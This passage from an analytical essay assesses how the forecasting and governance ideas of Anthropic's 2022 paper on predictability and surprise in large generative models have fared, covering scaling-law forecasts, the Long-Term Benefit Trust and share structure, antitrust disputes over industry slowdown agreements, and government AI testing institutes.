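If the jumps came only from all-or-nothing scoring, most of the policy argument would still hold, though the stronger claim that jumps are unpredictable in principle would not. The consequences of an ability are often all-or-nothing as well. A program with one wrong line may not run, and instructions for something dangerous may be useless if one step is wrong. For the public, a model that succeeds 81% of the time is very different from one that succeeds 0.8% of the time, even if accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly. Partial credit also helps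 only on tasks that somebody has thought to test. The recommendations on red teaming and search tools rest mainly on the difficulty of knowing what to test in such open-ended models, so they hardly depend on whether the jumps are real.

### Forecasting performance on particular tasks

Attempts to predict task performance in practice have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data from attempts to predict the task scores of large models from the loss of smaller ones. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, so a developer who relied on these trends would be wrong more often than right. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. The other 61% of cases are not all sudden jumps, since performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, so the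 question in Anthropic's paper about how often jumps occur still has no clear answer.

More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecast instead of seeking one formula for all tasks. The network extrapolates from a model's accuracy on a task so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The method also worked on families of models and tasks that were absent from its training data. This is an advance since 2022, but an average error can hide a large miss on one task. If that task measures a dangerous ability, the miss matters more for safety than good forecasts on the other 65.

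The method in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits that concern better. It estimates roughly the best score that models trained with a given amount of compute reach after further training, instead of the most likely score. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous the next model could be needs that upper limit. Forecasts should also allow for how people use a model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accurately predicted the scores of two small versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) by including prompt length as well as training compute.

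All these methods need a known task with a score. A developer can use them to predict how good its next model will be at something it already measures, but that covers only part of the surprise that worried Ganguli and colleagues.

### How predictable is the average?

The 2022 paper assumed that at least overall loss was predictable. OpenAI's record of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which Pachocki published in November 2026, casts some doubt on that. All the models were measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these data for METR and found a sevenfold acceleration that began in February 2026. The factor could be anywhere from four to ten depending on how one fits the lines, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

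The years before the break are just as odd, because there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026) points this out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where he also lists doubts about the data: the sample of code is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 gives him some support, though the change is less clear and the data are different.

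gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the scaling laws may have held throughout. One could check this by plotting loss against training compute instead of the date, a chart that Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see. Without such a chart, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's loss still follows from the resources it uses.

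The evidence fits less well with the paper's link between loss and useful ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of ability began rising faster at about the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in those years. Techkoll reports that loss fell much faster in 2026, while two broad indexes of ability showed no matching change in trend. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that improving this skill can raise test scores with little change in loss.

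Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss correlates with perceived performance in real use. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A company deciding how much to spend on its next model has the same difficulty predicting what the model will be able to do. Yet OpenAI kept building and releasing models through nearly three years in which its loss hardly improved, so the pressure to deploy evidently did not depend on the steady gains in loss that Ganguli and colleagues had stressed.

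## Company oversight, shared standards and government intervention

Testing for dangerous abilities does little good if developers can ignore the results. Ganguli and colleagues also recommended new forms of oversight, within companies and by governments, to change the incentives of businesses that build large generative models.

### A cautious recommendation

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that if models become more capable and take more resources to build, "it may be prudent to explore" governance structures that change companies' incentives. They expected a mixture of soft and hard regulation. Soft regulation means voluntary best practices that industry, academia, civil society and government draw up. It becomes hard regulation when governments turn those practices into standards and laws.

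"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" suggests two experiments for companies. A company could submit to an oversight body that criticises its decisions and publicly censures it for departing from the body's advice. Or it could give outsiders power within the company, for example by electing directors who represent civil society or academia. The paper also recommends that developers agree among themselves on best practices for building and releasing models, then seek comments from a wider group, perhaps through new independent organisations that set standards. It recommends that governments measure and monitor the harmful and beneficial capabilities of deployed systems, and support audits of models and of how companies develop them.

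These recommendations are all very general, and Ganguli and colleagues named no agency, no penalty, and no model size at which rules would begin to apply. This is partly excusable, since in early 2022 there were hardly any standards that a government could have written into law. Starting with voluntary practice gives everyone time to learn what works, but it also means that developers draft the first standards. The opening condition is odder, because Ganguli and colleagues argue in the rest of the paper that models will keep growing, so they must have thought the condition almost certain to be met.

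The vagueness also makes influence hard to trace, because nearly any later AI policy fits some part of the recommendation.

### Anthropic's own board

Anthropic was already planning something similar to electing directors to represent outsiders. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The trust grew out of this committee, so it did not result from the 2022 paper. The paper's example more likely came from the company's plans, though the recommendation does not mention them.

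In an ordinary American company, only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But the form gives nobody outside the company a means of holding directors to that purpose, so Anthropic created the trust to provide one. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

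By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), shows why the trust did not yet have a working majority. One of its seats had been empty since May, so the board had three trust directors and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and a director elected by investors. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

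Later that month the company applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) keeps the trust's right to elect most of the board and gives the seven co-founders a majority of the vote on almost everything else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
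|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One vote per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything, including the directors the trust does not elect |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

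The founders' class is a single share, and Anthropic cannot dilute its vote by issuing more stock. The founders could give away 98% of their holdings without losing control. Their share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. All seven founders, who now hold most of Anthropic's ordinary votes, are among the thirty people who wrote the 2022 paper, which recommended giving outsiders power over AI companies.

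Whether the trust fits the paper's description depends partly on who represents civil society and academia. The trustees' backgrounds are roughly suitable. They are Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. The directors whom they or their predecessors elected come from business and include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Business executives can represent the public's interests well, but no university or civic group can help choose the trustees or remove one who neglects those interests.

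The trustees' expertise has also changed. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust described its members as experts in AI and ethics. The first five included Paul Christiano, founder of an AI safety research organisation, but none of the four who held seats in October 2026 is known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

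Ganguli and colleagues wanted a broader group to influence deployment decisions in particular, but the trust influences these only indirectly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and they can replace directors who handle a release badly. This power is stronger than public censure, but it is a slow way to stop a release.

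The trust's independence has limits too. Anthropic included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but a trustee who may want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

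The trust is still more than most companies have tried. It gives people with no financial stake real power over the board, and Anthropic has called it an experiment that the company is not yet ready to recommend to others. But it only partly implements what the paper described. Outsiders choose most of the directors, but the insiders they are supposed to restrain can take that power back with enough support from staff.

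### Agreements between competitors

Ganguli and colleagues recommended that developers agree on best practices and that outsiders review those practices. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices, closely matches the first recommendation, but an industry body alone does not provide outside review.

Such agreements can also conflict with antitrust law, which the recommendation does not mention. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing red-teaming methods and agreeing to delay the next models could both count as best practices for deployment, but agreeing to delay is much riskier legally because it leaves customers with fewer choices. Developers that share red-teaming methods can still compete on everything they sell.

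This became a practical problem in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for rival companies to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

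Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. They argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company would not wait for one, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Public statements of intent do not prove an agreement, but the suit shows that following the paper's advice can carry legal risk, because a developer's public call for its rivals to be more careful may be used as evidence against it.

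Critics also doubt the companies' motives. The administration has called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Both criticisms concern agreements about the speed of development and have much less force against sharing safety methods.

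The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Almost none of them wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough. For example, the Justice Department can use a business review letter to tell companies whether it would be likely to challenge a plan they have described.

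One member of the panel also favoured guidance, but disputed that existing law already lets agencies and courts weigh safety against competition. Courts normally judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and it isn't clear that they may excuse harm to competition because the agreement makes a product safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work. A promise to release models more slowly for safety's sake seems to rest on a worryingly similar argument.

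Another contributor suggested that a standard-setting organisation, similar to the independent bodies Ganguli and colleagues had in mind, could deal with safety under existing law. A third wanted the government to regulate AI before harm occurs, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep it safe. If the government sets the rule, competitors don't need to agree on one. For any practice that slows releases, antitrust law is therefore a good reason to adopt binding rules sooner than the paper's gradual path implies.

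### Government testing

Anthropic pursued the request for government monitoring more concretely than the rest of the recommendation. Clark had already argued for the idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), which he wrote with Jess Whittlestone. In April 2023, Anthropic published *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, which concerned the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's specialist in measurement. Anthropic asked Congress to raise NIST's funding for AI by $15 million and add 22 posts, which would roughly double the agency's AI staff.

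These figures included the roughly $5 million and 11 posts NIST had already requested, so Anthropic was asking for about $10 million and 11 posts more. The whole increase was less than a third of what Anthropic later estimated it cost to train a single frontier system at the time. Anthropic had examined NIST's past budgets and found that Congress had last fully funded the agency's AI requests for fiscal year 2020.

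NIST would use the money to catalogue existing tests, check whether they were scientifically valid, and design better ones. It could also set up a voluntary public testbed for language models. Anthropic based this idea on NIST's long-running test of face recognition systems, which lets developers compare their products with others. The proposal cites *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* for the claim that harmful behaviour can emerge unpredictably and become apparent only after release. This citation directly links the paper to a specific policy request, although Anthropic wrote both documents.

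The proposal only partly fits the paper's reasoning. A testbed that developers use before release can catch known risks, but Anthropic cited the paper on harms that appear only in use. Finding those harms requires someone to monitor deployed systems, which Ganguli and colleagues had originally asked governments to do.

Later in 2023, the British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, the American one within NIST. Both institutes tested Anthropic's models under voluntary arrangements. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) urged the White House to preserve the American institute and to have NIST develop tests for national security risks. It also asked for a government team with technical and security expertise to assess deployed systems, and for secure computers for this work.

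By then, Anthropic was chiefly concerned with biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the 2022 paper had expressed at least as much concern about bias, toxic language and false information. Anthropic also relied more on the part of the paper's thesis that concerned predictability. Its newest model had become better at some tasks relevant to biological weapons, and the company argued, citing the trend in scaling laws, that many other systems would follow. A government that knows which dangers to expect can write tests for them in advance, but tests with this narrower focus may miss an ability that nobody expected.

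Anthropic also came closer to asking for binding rules. It wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers to test for them. The government would first need to be able to gather and judge that evidence. This proposal follows the paper's path from voluntary practice to law, but it is clearer and sets a condition that can be checked.

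Both institutes continued under new names that reflect the same shift in focus. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The American institute survived, as Anthropic had asked, but so many companies and researchers had dealings with it that its survival is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, and even weaker evidence that the 2022 paper had any.

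### Outside auditors

The paper recommended audits of both development practices and the models themselves. A company can follow every procedure it has promised to follow and still release a model with an ability that nobody has noticed, and checking for that requires access to the model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators embedded in the company, whatever its competitors do. These evaluators would be better placed to find such an ability than an auditor who reviews procedures. The offer is voluntary, so it falls under the paper's soft regulation, and Anthropic keeps some influence over the evaluators because it can withdraw the invitation.

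### The paper in regulatory proposals

Policy writers have used the paper more for its account of the problem than for its governance recommendation. Anthropic cited it when writing to NIST about the unpredictable harm AI models can cause, and GovAI had earlier cited it for a similar point in its 2022 comments on NAIRR. Both then proposed their own measures, which were more specific than anything in the paper.

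*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, bases its case for regulation on the same combination of smooth average improvement and sudden gains in particular abilities. Anderljung and colleagues call the result the "unexpected capabilities problem". They conclude that developers should have to test their most capable models thoroughly before release, and propose safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and enforcement powers that could include licences. These proposals would be far more useful to a regulator than the 2022 paper's advice to explore governance structures.

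GovAI's earlier comments show that people there knew Anthropic's paper well, so some influence on the argument is plausible. But Wei and colleagues' work had made sudden gains widely known by 2023, and anyone could have taken the point from that work. Anthropic itself cited a newer source when it told the White House in 2025 to expect rapid advances in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. That source was the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

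Some regulation was also under way before the paper appeared. Ganguli and colleagues cite the European Commission's proposed AI law as evidence that legislators were already trying to address the problem. The European Union adopted that law in 2024, and it includes duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It is a clear example of the binding regulation that the paper anticipated.

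### A developer advising on its own regulation

Anthropic was advising governments on how to regulate large generative models while building and selling them. It could benefit from rules that suited its own methods or that smaller competitors could not afford to meet. This risk is greatest where the advice is vague, because companies that help fill in the details can do so in their own favor.

Clark acknowledged in 2023 that it was "a little weird" for a company like Anthropic to make such proposals. In an interview with VentureBeat about the NIST plan, he argued that industry would otherwise do nearly all the work of measuring AI, because it was spending the money, and that public funding would bring in government and academia. He described the concentration of research in a few companies as a problem in itself, and hoped that publishing the proposal would persuade others to publish theirs.

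This is a good defence of the NIST proposal. A better-funded public laboratory can check Anthropic's claims as easily as anyone else's, and Congress can fund one without trusting Anthropic. It is a weaker defence of the governance recommendation, which lets a company design its own oversight. Anthropic chose the first trustees and wrote the rules under which stockholders can overrule them. As of early October 2026, it had not published the trust agreement. loops argues that it should, because the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models.

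Clark's answer also doesn't explain why a company that expects unforeseeable harm should build the models at all. Anthropic has argued that effective safety research depends on having frontier models to study, and that it must succeed commercially to set an example that other developers will follow. The research argument has some merit if some abilities appear only in large models. But any developer can make the same argument, and the paper lists scientific value among the motives that lead institutions to build large models despite not knowing what they can do. A need for research could justify building a model and studying it in private, but it is a much weaker justification for selling the model. To justify sales, Anthropic relies on the claim that its commercial success makes the rest of the industry safer.
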